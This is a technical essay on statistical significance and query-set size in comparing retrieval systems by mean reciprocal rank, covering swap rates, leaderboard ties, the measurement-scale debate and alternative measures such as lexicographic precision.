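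Missed differences also matter because they lead researchers to discard systems that really are better, as McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) point out in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*. Using the Tukey test on 1,711 pairs of systems, they counted 929 missed differences with 10 queries and 760 with 30. The small number of queries doesn't explain all of these misses, because the experiment also replaced human relevance labels with cruder automatic ones.

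### The objection to averaging

All the tests of the mean assume that mean reciprocal rank is worth estimating. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, argues that it is not, and lists "Thou shalt not compute MRR" as the first of ten rules.

1. Means and t-tests add and subtract scores, so they treat equal differences in score as equal amounts of whatever the score measures. Scores with this property form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius.
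2. Moving an answer from first place to second costs 0.5. Moving it from second to third costs 0.17, and moving it from second place to nowhere costs 0.5 again.
3. Nobody has shown that these steps match the loss in usefulness. A user may mind a missing answer far more than one in second place.
4. Reciprocal ranks therefore give only an order from better to worse. They form an ordinal scale, for which a median is meaningful but a mean is not.

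Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, develop this argument from measurement theory, which specifies the calculations each kind of scale allows. They propose replacing a measure's possible values with evenly spaced ones in the same order. For MRR@5, first to fifth place would then score 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Doing this for six common measures, including reciprocal rank, substantially changed the order of average scores and the results of significance tests.

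In Fuhr's example, system A ranks the first relevant document 1st, 2nd and 4th on three queries, and system B ranks it 2nd on all three. A has the higher MRR (0.58 compared with 0.50), but B has the higher mean on the evenly spaced scale (0.80 compared with 0.73). The order of the systems depends on the scale even if these three queries are the whole population and there is no sampling noise.

The same thing happens with the 50 queries from the start of this discussion of tests. With even spacing and a cut-off of 5, B's MRR lead of 0.003 becomes a lead of 0.072 for A, with a t-test p-value of 0.0002. The Wilcoxon test's result can change too, because the test orders the differences by size, and Fuhr rules the test out for this reason. Only the sign test is unaffected by any rescaling that keeps the order.

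It is easy to check whether a rescaling could reverse two models. Let H_k be the share of queries with a correct answer in the top k. Then

MRR = H₁/2 + H₂/6 + H₃/12 + … + H_k/(k(k + 1)) + …

Any other score that falls with rank gives a similar sum with different weights. If one model has at least as large a share of answers in the top k as the other at every k, it can't score lower on any of them. In the joint example, A has 57% of answers in first place and B has 53%, and their shares in the top two are 75% and 73%. A is therefore ahead on every such score. The order of Fuhr's two systems can depend on the score because system A leads at k = 1 and system B leads at k = 2.

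Fuhr recommends averaging the positions themselves, since a position measures the user's effort. But this requires assigning a position to answers the model never finds, and rare failures can dominate the average. Among 100 queries, one answer in 1,000th place adds about 10 to the mean position.

### The replies

Moffat (2022) argues in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that an interval scale doesn't require evenly spaced observations. If a university pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, the average salary is meaningful even though the grades themselves can't be averaged. Moffat then imagines a search company that learns from market research that users would pay 1 cent for a results page with the answer first, 0.5 cents if it is second, 0.33 cents if it is third, and so on. The MRR is then the average payment per query in cents.

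In this account, a user may consider the step from first to second place as bad as the step from second place to a miss. Sakai had already asked, in a 2020 response that Moffat discusses, why this could never match a user's view. Moffat also notes that both Fuhr and Ferrante and colleagues accept one version of the measure rank-biased precision as an interval scale. With a single relevant document, that version scores 0.5 for first place, 0.25 for second and 0 for a miss, so the two steps are equal, as they are in reciprocal rank.

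According to Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, guidelines for senior reviewers at the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval described reciprocal rank as "difficult to interpret as interval scale". When Moffat asked Ferro about the salary example, Ferro replied that the average should not be computed if no other salary levels exist, because the four levels are unevenly spaced. Moffat counters that weights on a beam have a balance point however they are spaced. Moffat also argues that replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones creates a different measure with different assumptions about users.

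In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante and colleagues agree that user satisfaction is the ultimate goal. They also say they were no more criticising past research than a discussion of modern building techniques criticises the pyramids.

The salary example convincingly answers the demand for even spacing, which is the weaker part of the objection. The demand for evidence about usefulness is stronger, and Moffat largely accepts it by requiring an external reason for each value. The search company's market research is invented, so it shows only that users could value results in proportion to 1/r.

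The sampling theory holds whatever the scores mean, so a t-test is a valid test of whether two models differ in true MRR. To conclude that one model is more useful, we also need to argue that 1/r reflects what users want, and collecting more queries can't show that. Moffat recommends choosing the measure first and then a suitable test.

### What to report

A comparison should give the two MRRs with their cut-off, the gap, a 95% interval for the gap from the paired differences, and the number of queries. A test of 1,000 queries that matched the joint example exactly would be reported as "MRR 0.660 and 0.630, gap 0.030 (0.005 to 0.055), n = 1,000". Because the interval extends down to 0.005, the true gap could be trivially small.

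Fuhr suggests reporting only as many decimals as one observation could change. With n queries, a single query can change the MRR by up to 1/n, so this rule gives two decimals for 50 queries and three for 1,000. Fuhr also advises against reporting percentage improvements. If a system's scores on two queries change from 0.20 and 0.50 to 0.18 and 0.54, its mean rises by about 3%, but the average of the two percentage changes (−10% and +8%) is −1%.

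To judge a correction for multiple tests, readers also need to know how many models, variants and measures the researchers tried, and which comparisons they planned in advance. If the researchers reused a public test set, their own count is incomplete, because other teams have already run tests on those queries. Fuhr proposes including those teams' published tests in the correction, but this still leaves out the unpublished ones.

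*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, a recent paper, reports paired bootstrap intervals for two rerankers on 1,656 queries. A reranker trained on biomedical text improved MRR@10 over keyword search by 5.7 points (interval 4.2 to 7.2), and a general-purpose reranker improved it by 1.2 points (−0.5 to 2.8). The interval widths imply a σ_D of about 0.31 for the first comparison and 0.34 for the second, which can help in planning a similar test.

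The most useful addition is a file with the rank of the first correct answer for every query and model. With it, a reader can calculate σ_D for any pair of models, change the cut-off, try another scale, or compare a new model on the same queries. A reader can also make corrections that the original analysis left out, such as accounting for related queries. The 1,656 biology queries concern only 862 genes, but the bootstrap resampled individual queries. Resampling by gene, with each gene's queries kept together, would show whether the published intervals are too narrow.

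## How often do real query sets disagree about which system is better?

Where published data allow a check, real query sets rank two systems in different orders roughly as often as the normal formula predicts. If the measured gap is twice its standard error, a second set of the same size reverses the order about 8% of the time. For near-ties, which are common at the top of leaderboards, the rate is roughly 30% to 45%.

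### The swap method

A researcher with only one test set can measure how often query sets disagree by splitting it. Voorhees and Buckley (2002) did this with TREC results in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*. They compared systems on two topic sets of equal size with no topics in common, and measured the swap rate, which is how often the two sets disagreed about which system was better. Each set could contain at most half of the test's topics, so they measured the rate directly for up to 25 topics and extrapolated it to larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected. For average precision on 50 topics, two systems had to differ by about 0.05 to 0.06 before their order was reliable.

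Voorhees later applied the method to the 500 questions of the 2002 question-answering track.

1. Choose a set size from 1 to 250, and draw two disjoint question sets of that size at random.
2. Score every run on both sets.
3. For each pair of runs, put the measured gap into one of 21 bins, most of them 0.01 wide, and note whether the two sets disagree about the order.
4. Repeat this ten times. In each bin, divide the number of disagreements by the number of cases.
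5. Fit a falling exponential curve to each bin's rates for sizes above 20, and extend it to 500 questions.

The two sets in a trial are independent samples, but the ten trials reuse the same 500 questions, so they provide less information than ten trials with new questions would. Voorhees warns that the overlap could bias the estimated rates.

### What a swap rate means

Suppose two systems have a fixed true gap, and a query set of a given size puts the weaker one ahead with probability p. Two independent sets disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. The first can be wrong and the second right, or the other way round, so

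swap rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

When the wrong-order probability p is small, the swap rate s is about twice p. The swap rate can't exceed 50%, the rate for two equally good systems. In the joint example with 200 queries, p is 14.7%, so two query sets disagree 25% of the time. Solving for p in terms of the swap rate gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2s))/2.

The bins in the swap method group pairs by their measured gap, not their true gap, so they need a different formula. Let g be the gap measured on the first set and e its standard error. If all true gaps were equally likely beforehand, the true gap is normally distributed around g with standard deviation e. The second set adds an error of its own, also with standard deviation e. Its measured gap is therefore normally distributed around g with standard deviation e√2, and it has the opposite sign with probability

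Φ(−g/(e√2)).

| Gap, in standard errors | If this is the true gap: one set is wrong | If this is the true gap: two sets disagree | If this is the measured gap: a new set disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

A swap doesn't show which of the two query sets was wrong. When the measured gap is two standard errors, the chance that the true order is reversed is 2.3%, but a new set disagrees 7.9% of the time, usually because the new set ranks the systems wrongly. Voorhees calls the swap rate an "error rate", which makes a single test sound less reliable than it is.

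### Theory and observation at TREC

Voorhees estimated that when two systems differ by 0.05 on one set of 500 questions, another set of 500 would reverse their order about 8% of the time. The gap had to be at least 0.07 to bring this swap rate below 5%.

These two figures agree fairly well with the normal formula. The bin that starts at 0.05 extends to 0.06, so a typical gap in it is 0.055, and a swap rate of 8% then implies a standard error of about 0.028. With that standard error, the formula gives swap rates of 4.8% for the next bin and 2.8% for the one that starts at 0.07. Voorhees's threshold of 0.07 is one bin higher than the formula's, which is 0.06 only because 4.8% falls just below the 5% cutoff.

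The extrapolation probably makes the rates for 500 questions a little too low. For a fixed measured gap, the rate given by the normal formula eventually falls more slowly than an exponential curve fitted to the early part. For example, if the true rate at 500 questions is 8%, the formula gives 26.5% at 100 questions and 16.0% at 250. An exponential curve through those two points gives only 6.9% at 500.

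The 2002 track used a confidence-weighted score instead of MRR. Each system gave one answer per question and sorted the questions by its confidence in the answers. The score was the share of correct answers up to each position in that list, averaged over all positions. A mistake near the top lowers many of these shares, so a few questions can have a large effect on the score. If the score were a simple average over questions, a standard error of 0.028 would correspond to a σ_D of 0.62, compared with 0.405 in the joint example.

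For MRR, a swap rate of 5% requires a measured gap of 1.645 × √2, or 2.33, standard errors. With the σ_D of the joint example, that gap is 0.133 for 50 questions, 0.067 for the 200 questions of the first question-answering track, and 0.042 for 500.

The question-answering studies' findings about MRR mostly concern a different source of error, the assessors. NIST rescored the runs using different assessors' judgements and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of runs that change order is (1 − τ)/2. The TREC-8 and 2001 tracks both used MRR. Voorhees reports an average τ of 0.956 for TREC-8, so about 2.2% of pairs changed order. The average for 2001 was 0.967, or about 1.7% of pairs.

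In 2002, the average τ fell to 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the number of correct answers. Voorhees expected some decline, because one response per question provides less information than five. But τ also depends on which runs are compared, so comparing figures from different years doesn't isolate the effect of the measure.

These rankings all used the same questions, so a high τ doesn't show that a new set of questions would give the same order. However, nearly all the pairs whose order depended on the choice of assessor were already too close for 500 questions to separate. When Voorhees compared three single-assessor rankings with the official one for 2002, 177 pairs changed places. Only four of them had gaps of 0.05 or more, and none had a gap of 0.07 or more.

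### Ten web search engines

In *A Framework for Determining Necessary Query Set Sizes to Evaluate Web Search* (2005), Jensen, Beitzel and colleagues examined whether significant results would hold up on other query sets. They drew 896 random queries from two days of AOL's search log and sent them to ten search engines, including Google, Yahoo and MSN. For each query, they pooled the engines' top ten results, which gave an average of about 43 different pages. Assessors marked each page as relevant or not and chose the single best one. The researchers calculated reciprocal rank from the position of that best page, and average precision from all the relevant pages in the top ten.

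Jensen and colleagues then drew 2,401 bootstrap samples of 850 queries. On each sample they compared all 45 pairs of engines with one-sided Wilcoxon tests in both directions. They chose this test because the scores did not fit any standard distribution. Among results with a p-value below 0.05, 12% of those for MRR and 7% of those for average precision came from pairs that did not differ significantly on the full 896 queries. They concluded that a single test is unreliable even with 850 queries.

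The 12% is not a false-alarm rate, because the full set of 896 queries is itself a sample, and some pairs without a significant difference on it may still have a real one. The figure also depends heavily on how many pairs are near the significance threshold. If engine A leads engine B by 1.5 standard errors on the full set, just short of the 1.645 needed for significance, about 43% of the resamples would show a significant lead. If it leads by six standard errors, practically every resample would also show a significant lead.

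Ordinary sampling noise could produce both percentages. If the 45 gaps on the full set were spread evenly between 0 and about 5 standard errors, the normal formula would give 12%. If they were spread evenly between 0 and about 7 standard errors, it would give 7%. Jensen and colleagues don't report the gaps for all pairs, so this shows only that sampling noise alone is a plausible explanation.

To address this, they reported the share of resamples in which one engine was significantly better, and called it the confidence in the result. They used a 10% significance level for this part. Engine E2, with an average precision of 0.620, repeatably outperformed E3, with 0.611. They called E5 and E3 tied because the confidence grew so slowly with the number of queries.

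A lead of 0.009 is small for 896 queries. It could reach 2.5 standard errors in a t-test only if σ_D were about 0.11 or less. The two engines may have returned very similar results, or the Wilcoxon test may have detected a lopsided pattern of wins.

If the noise is normal, counting significant resamples leads to the same decisions as a single test on the full set with a stricter threshold. A pair with a lead of z standard errors on the full set is significant at the 10% level in a share Φ(z − 1.28) of resamples of the same size. That share reaches 90% when z is 2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 in a single one-sided test.

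The confidence is also too high as an estimate of how often the same system would win on new queries. Resampling treats the measured lead as the true one, which ignores the sampling noise in the original 896 queries. Including that noise, as in the formula for a measured gap, lowers a confidence of 90% to Φ(1.28/√2), or 82%.

Their best-known conclusion is that an evaluation needs at least 650 queries. To reach it, they drew several subsets of 700 queries from the 896 and took resamples of 650 from each subset. If any subset gave a pair of engines at least 98.4% confidence for average precision, or 97.8% for MRR, the full set always gave that pair at least 90%. They found no reliable threshold for confidence levels above 90%.

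The figure of 650 is therefore the number of queries at which the confidence estimates became dependable, and comparing two close engines may take far more. Each subset is also drawn from the full set, which makes the two more likely to agree. The gap between two engines on 700 of the 896 queries differs from the gap on all 896 by only about a third as much as it would if the two sets were drawn separately, so a research group with its own 700 queries can't rely on the same thresholds.

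### The MS MARCO document leaderboard

Much larger test sets don't necessarily settle the order of the best systems. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2021) examines the MS MARCO leaderboard for document search, which uses MRR@100 on 5,793 test queries, each with one relevant document. Between August 2020 and April 2021, 13 runs (R1 to R13 in the paper) took first place in succession.

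Lin and colleagues compared R1 with each later leader, and R13 with R11 and R12, using a t-test and two kinds of Wilcoxon test. They used the true scores because the public ones are deliberately distorted to stop entrants from working out the hidden answers. R5, which led R1 by 0.0244, was the first to show a significant improvement over it on all three tests. R4, which led by 0.0179, had p-values between 0.0005 and 0.014. These are all below 0.05, but two of them are not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 14 comparisons. At the top, R13 led R12 by 0.0024, with a t-test p-value of 0.75.

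The gains from one leader to the next were much smaller than 0.0244. Subtracting successive leads over R1 gives 12 gains, with a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.0125. In a February 2021 preprint by Lin and colleagues, the tenth leader's gain over the ninth was 0.0110, one of the largest, and the t-test p-value was still 0.15.

The researchers were surprised that tests on more than 5,000 queries could not detect smaller differences. In the preprint, they concluded that low power was not the problem. They blamed MRR for combining outcomes that are not comparable, such as ranking a relevant result lower and missing it entirely. But their p-values suggest that the tests did lack power.

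A t-test's p-value shows how many standard errors the gap is from zero. For R12 and R13, a p-value of 0.7546 corresponds to 0.313 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.0024/0.313, or about 0.0077. Multiplying by √5,793 gives a σ_D of 0.58. The last column of the table shows what the p-values would be if the runs had a correlation of 0.6 instead of none.

| Runs | Gap | t-test p-value | Implied standard error | p-value at ρ = 0.6 |
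|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0.0027 | 0.72 | 0.0076 | 0.57 |
| R1 and R3 | 0.0152 | 0.038 | 0.0073 | 0.001 |
| R1 and R5 | 0.0244 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 | under 0.000001 |
| R11 and R13 | 0.0046 | 0.55 | 0.0077 | 0.34 |
| R12 and R13 | 0.0024 | 0.75 | 0.0077 | 0.62 |

With a standard error of 0.0077, a true gap of 0.0152 has about a 50% chance of being significant at the 5% level, even before any correction. An 80% chance requires a true gap of about 0.022. This much noise would produce the high threshold that surprised the researchers, whatever the merits of MRR.

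### Why is the implied error so large?

A σ_D of 0.58 is surprisingly high for two runs on the same queries. Good models have a σ of about 0.4, and two uncorrelated runs with a σ of 0.41 each would have a σ_D of 0.58. Even if both runs had a σ of 0.5, the highest possible value, their correlation would be only 0.32. The earlier evidence suggests that the correlation is usually around 0.5 for models tested on the same queries, and higher for closely related models.

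An unpaired t-test would explain the result, because it ignores the correlation. But the paper also gives figures that don't depend on this test. R12 and R13 both missed the relevant document on 1% of queries. Only R12 found it on 10%, and only R13 on 11%. R12 therefore missed it on 12% of queries and R13 on 11%. If their misses were independent, both would miss it on 0.12 × 0.11, or 1.3%, of queries. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss it on about 7%.

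In all 14 comparisons, the published share of joint misses is within 1.4 percentage points of the share expected if the runs missed queries independently. This includes R5, R6 and R7, which came from the same team as R1 and so might be expected to fail on the same queries more often than the other runs.

Lin and colleagues also ran t-tests they describe as paired on the queries that both runs answered. For R12 and R13, those queries were 78% of the total. The gap was 0.0021 and the p-value was 0.81, which again implies a σ_D of about 0.58.

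The scores on queries that only one run answered provide another check. R12 leads R1 by 0.0567. On the 72% of queries that both answered, R12's MRR is higher by 0.0328, which contributes 0.0236 to the lead. The remaining 0.0331 must be R12's contribution from the 16% of queries that only it answered, minus R1's contribution from the 10% that only R1 answered. If each run did as well on these queries as on the shared ones, the difference would be 0.16 × 0.515 − 0.10 × 0.482, or 0.034, which is close to 0.0331 given that the percentages are rounded. Yet queries that another good system misses are usually harder, so one would expect lower scores on them and a smaller contribution.

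These patterns come from arithmetic on published tables, and they don't prove that anything went wrong. They would all appear if the analysis had matched one run's result for a query with another run's result for a different query. They would also appear if the runs succeeded and failed independently, though that would be unusual. Deciding between these explanations requires each run's score on each query.

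A correlation of 0.6 between the top two runs' per-query scores would reduce the standard error of their difference from 0.0077 to 0.0049, equivalent to having 2.5 times as many queries. The smallest gap significant at the 5% level would fall from 0.015 to 0.0095. Of the 12 steps between successive leaders on the leaderboard, two exceed 0.0095 and none exceeds 0.015.

The order of the top two runs remains uncertain. Their measured gap is 0.0024, and a new set of 5,793 queries would reverse them about 41% of the time if they are uncorrelated and 36% of the time if their correlation is 0.6. Detecting a true gap of this size with 80% probability would take about 465,000 queries in the first case and 186,000 in the second.

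### Resampling tasks in 2026

Recent benchmarks often estimate swap rates by bootstrap, but they differ in what they resample. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) compares retrieval models on 551 small tasks, most with 50 to 200 queries, taken from 35 existing benchmarks in 43 languages. It scores models by NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged within each benchmark and then across benchmarks. To estimate the noise, Tateno resampled the tasks within each benchmark 2,000 times, keeping each task's queries fixed, and recalculated the ranking of 33 models each time.

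The best model scored 64.93 and ranked first in all 2,000 rounds. The next three scored 63.80, 63.68 and 63.64, and pairs of them swapped places in 31% to 45% of rounds, though an appendix gives 30% to 40%. Tateno advises against ranking one model above another when their scores differ by less than one point.

In a bootstrap, each redrawn score scatters around the measured score, so two models with a measured gap of g swap places with probability of about Φ(−g/e), where e is the standard error of the gap, without the √2 that applies to disjoint sets. If every gap has a standard error of 0.32 points, this formula gives 35% for second and third place, 45% for third and fourth, and 31% for second and fourth. It gives 0.02% for first and second place, or less than one expected swap in 2,000 rounds. A single standard error thus reproduces both the frequent swaps among the lower places and their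 absence at the top. On an independent set of tasks, the three close pairs would swap somewhat more often, 36% to 46% of the time.

Rankings would look far less stable if judged by the error bars for single models. Tateno's 95% intervals are about ±2.1 points around a model's score, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.07. If the models' errors were independent, the gap between the top two would have a standard error of 1.5, and they would change places in 23% of rounds. A standard error of 0.32 for the gap implies a correlation of about 0.96 between their errors.

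These rates describe what happens when the mix of tasks changes, not how often two models would change places on a new set of queries for a single task, which may have only 50 queries to average over. Tateno also notes that the bootstrap leaves out the randomness in how the small tasks were selected from the original datasets.

### Resampling queries in 2026

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) resampled individual queries in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, which tested whether a language model could replace human assessors. The model judged every document returned by any of 11 retrieval systems, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the one from human labels. They used four datasets with 50 to 648 queries and, for the main analysis, NDCG@10.

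Eleven systems make 55 pairs per dataset, or 220 in all. Nelson and colleagues report that the two sets of labels disagreed about the order of 27 pairs, though the agreement counts in their table imply 29. They then redrew the queries 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time. They called a pair uncertain if the system that usually came second under the human labels came first in more than 5% of rounds. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 concerned uncertain pairs, so they concluded that only the other seven were genuine differences.

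The 5% rule is equivalent to requiring a measured gap of less than 1.645 standard errors. It treats a pair that changes places in 6% of rounds the same as one that does so in 49%. On the Natural Questions dataset, with 500 queries, the top two systems differed by less than 0.001 and changed places in more than 40% of rounds. This is expected, because the normal formula gives a rate above 40% for such a gap whenever σ_D is more than about 0.09.

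Changing the labels caused the disagreements. Query sampling can't have, because both rankings used the same queries. The bootstrap shows only that the human ranking was too uncertain on those 20 pairs to serve as a reliable standard, so the language model may have been right about some of them and wrong about others. TREC-COVID had the most disagreements, with 12 among its 55 pairs. It also had just 50 queries, though Nelson and colleagues point to its specialised medical subject as a reason for the lower agreement.

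The team then compared 62 configurations of a retrieval system for financial news, using 303 queries. The two best had mean average precision scores of 0.461 and 0.459. Even if σ_D were as low as 0.1, the standard error of this gap would be 0.006, and a new set of 303 queries would reverse the order about 40% of the time. After considering speed and cost, the team chose the second configuration, which stores 256 numbers per text instead of 768.

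## Would another measure separate the models with fewer queries?

If queries have several correct answers, measures that also count those after the first can often separate two models with fewer queries than MRR. If each query has only one correct answer, averaging the logarithm of its rank can also reduce the number of queries needed, though only very slightly when both models are close to perfect. But another measure may put the models in a different order, so the saving is useful only if that order usually matches the one that matters.

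### How often reciprocal ranks tie

Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first correct answer. Suppose a query has five correct answers. If model A ranks them first to fifth, and model B ranks one of them first and the rest below 100th place, both models score 1.

Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, calculates how often such ties would happen by chance. Take N items, of which m are correct, and a ranking whose first correct answer is in position p. A second ranking, in random order, ties with it if its first correct answer is also in position p. Its other m − 1 correct answers must then lie somewhere in the N − p positions below. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(N − p, m − 1) ways to place them, out of C(N, m) ways to place all m answers. Therefore

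P(tie) = C(N − p, m − 1)/C(N, m).

With one correct answer among N items, the probability of a tie is 1/N for every position p. With m correct answers, where m is greater than one, a tie is most likely in first place, where its probability is m/N. For 1,000 items and ten correct answers, the probability is 1% if the first ranking has a correct answer in first place and 0.4% if its highest correct answer is in 100th place.

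Real models tie much more often, because good models tend to put a correct answer in the first few places. On 15 TREC test sets, Diaz found that two runs had the same reciprocal rank in 15% to 81% of cases. The highest figure comes from document search in the 2021 Deep Learning track. According to *Atomized Search Length* (2022), neural systems in the 2020 track were already near-optimal for top-ranked documents. In the geometric model from earlier, better models also tie more often. Two independent models with a chance p of a correct answer at each position tie with probability p/(2 − p), which is 33% at p = 0.5 and 82% at p = 0.9.

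A tie doesn't in itself weaken a test, since a difference of zero adds little noise. But the ignored answers might have shown which model was better.

### Breaking ties with the later answers

Diaz's alternative, lexicographic precision, compares two rankings by the position of their first correct answer. If the positions are the same, it compares the second correct answers, then the third, and so on. In one of Diaz's examples, both rankings have their first correct answer in second place, so the ranking with its next correct answer in fourth place beats the one with its next in eighth.

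There are two ways to score a win. The size version uses the difference between the reciprocal positions at the first point where the rankings differ, here 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125. The sign version counts every win as 1. On the TREC test sets, the share of ties fell to between 0.2% and 5%.

The table gives the share of system pairs that differed significantly at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, for six of Diaz's 18 test sets.

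| Test set | Queries | Ties in reciprocal rank | Significant, reciprocal rank | Significant, size version | Significant, sign version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2004 | 249 | 44% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Web, 2014 | 50 | 42% | 14.0% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Deep Learning documents, 2019 | 43 | 68% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Deep Learning passages, 2020 | 54 | 50% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 39.5% |
| Deep Learning documents, 2021 | 57 | 81% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
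| Film recommendations | 6,005 | 21% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

The size version found more significant pairs than reciprocal rank on 16 of the 18 test sets, ranging from negligibly more to more than twice as many. The sign version did worse than reciprocal rank on five test sets. Like the sign test, it also tests a hypothesis other than equal means.

Lexicographic precision never reverses a difference in reciprocal rank on a single query, but it can reverse the difference in the average. Suppose that on 2% of queries, A ranks the first correct answer first and B ranks it second, which gives A a lead of 0.01 in MRR. On another 10%, both models rank a correct answer first, but B's next correct answer is second and A's is third. These queries give B 0.1 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.017, so B is ahead on the size version of lexicographic precision. A significant difference in lexicographic precision therefore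 does not imply a significant difference in MRR.

When a query has only one correct answer, there are no later answers to compare, and the size version is identical to reciprocal rank. Diaz points out that many test sets have only one *labelled* answer per query. MS MARCO is one of these, but its collection contains many unlabelled relevant passages. Labelling more of them would make the method usable there.

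### Earlier comparisons of measures

McKechnie and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of system pairs with a significant difference. If the test is valid, its false-alarm rate is the same for every measure, so higher sensitivity means more power. Sensitivity also depends on the systems and the number of queries, so it is useful only for comparing measures on the same data.

*Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) measures a metric's discriminative power by running a bootstrap test on every pair of systems. The same tests estimate how large the difference between two systems' scores must be to reach significance. The results generally agreed with those of the swap method. On the download page for *BOOTS*, a program for these tests, Sakai now calls a randomised Tukey test of all pairs together more appropriate.

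Sakai applied both methods to four data sets from NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, in *On the Properties of Evaluation Metrics for Finding One Highly Relevant Document* (2007). Reciprocal rank was the least sensitive of the five measures. The second least sensitive was a weighted version that also accounts for how relevant the first relevant document is. The three most sensitive were the O-measure, which also stops at the first relevant document, and the P-measure and P⁺-measure, which continue to the most relevant document in the list. The other four measures use grades of relevance, while reciprocal rank treats a partly relevant document like a highly relevant one. At least part of their advantage therefore depends on graded labels, which many MRR test sets lack.

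Other measures that depend only on the top of the list have a similar weakness. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, compared retrieval methods on many query sets and counted how often a set contradicted the usual order of the methods. The average error rate for precision at 30, the share of relevant documents in the top 30, was about twice that of average precision. For precision at 10, they recommended either many more than 50 queries or a very large difference between the scores.

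By the normal formula, lowering the probability of ranking two models in the wrong order from 10% to 5% takes 1.6 times as many queries, and lowering it from 4% to 2% takes 1.4 times as many. The number of queries needed is therefore not proportional to the ratio of error rates.

Top-heavy measures have an advantage when assessors judge only part of each list. Lu and Moffat found that, on most established test collections, the depth of evaluation affected system rankings less under these measures than under measures that depend on finding all relevant documents. A measure that needs fewer queries may therefore need more labels per query.

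### Rank-Deviation Quality

The study of hotel and restaurant searches by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, directly reports how many queries each measure needs. They wrote it to introduce their own measure, Rank-Deviation Quality (RDQ), which requires a list of correct answers in order of preference. Each item from that list that appears in a model's results gets a weight based on its position in the results. A penalty reduces the weight if the item's place in the preferred order differs from the place expected at that position.

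For example, if a model returns the five correct answers but swaps the best two, the strict version of RDQ falls from 1 to 0.85. Reciprocal rank stays at 1, because any of the five counts as correct.

They tested 13 versions of RDQ and other measures on the top five results of 66 pairs of systems. They did not test MRR. The closest measure they tested was rank-biased precision with a parameter of 0.5, whose weights halve with each position. Diaz shows that this score puts any two rankings in the same order as lexicographic precision. With a parameter of 0.9, the weights fall by only a tenth with each position.

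| Measure | Median power with 100 queries | Median queries for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| RDQ, strict penalty | 35.3% | 350 |
| RDQ, lenient penalty | 29.2% | 400 |
| RDQ, simple ratio penalty | 29.0% | 375 |
| Rank-biased precision, 0.9 | 28.7% | 450 |
| NDCG, right-or-wrong labels | 23.0% | 475 |
| Average precision | 17.7% | 1,000 |
| Rank-biased precision, 0.5 | 16.5% | 750 |

The strict version of RDQ needed less than half as many queries as the most top-heavy measure. The comparison between the two versions of rank-biased precision is more informative about MRR, because neither is the researchers' own measure and both use the same labels. Giving more weight to lower positions reduced the number of queries needed from 750 to 450. MRR, which ignores even more of the list, would probably have been near the bottom of the table.

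RDQ doesn't lead on every dataset. On 221 queries from the Deep Learning tracks, NDCG with graded labels had a median power of 43.7% at 100 queries, compared with 36.7% for the best version of RDQ, though this comparison used only four systems. RDQ also showed little benefit on the 100 hotel and restaurant queries with at most three correct answers, where its three versions had a median power of 0% to 7.3% and every other measure had 0%.

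Zhou and colleagues suggest that part of RDQ's advantage may be "mechanical rather than semantic". Its finely graded scores produce fewer ties, which can make small differences easier to detect whether or not they mean anything.

### When each query has one correct answer

When each query has one correct answer, every measure is a function of that answer's rank, R. *OntologyBench* (2026), a test of biomedical search, reports two such measures, MRR@k and the share of queries with a correct answer in the top k, for k = 1, 5 and 10. Another option is the average of ln R, the natural logarithm of the rank, for which lower values are better.

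The geometric model lets us compare these measures. Let f(R) be the score for one query, σ_f its standard deviation, and s_f the slope of its mean with respect to the strength p. If two models differ in strength by a small Δ, their mean scores differ by about s_fΔ. If the correlation between the two models' scores is the same for every measure, the required number of queries is proportional to (σ_f/s_f)².

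At p = 0.5, the share of answers in first place requires 1.47 times as many queries as MRR. Its mean is p, so its slope is 1 and its variance is p(1 − p). This gives a (σ_f/s_f)² of 0.25, compared with (0.319/0.773)², or 0.170, for MRR. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models, detecting the difference between p = 0.50 and p = 0.52 with 80% power takes about 3,400 queries with MRR, 4,900 with the share in first place and 2,800 with the mean log rank.

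The table gives the number of queries each measure needs, relative to MRR. In the last row, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries, and the better model has slightly more queries with a high p. Answers then take position r with probability 1/(r(r + 1)), so half are in first place and 9% are below tenth.

| Case | True MRR | Share in first place | Share in top ten | Mean log rank | Mean rank |
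|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.26 | 3.4 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.06 | over 10 million | 0.97 | 0.95 |
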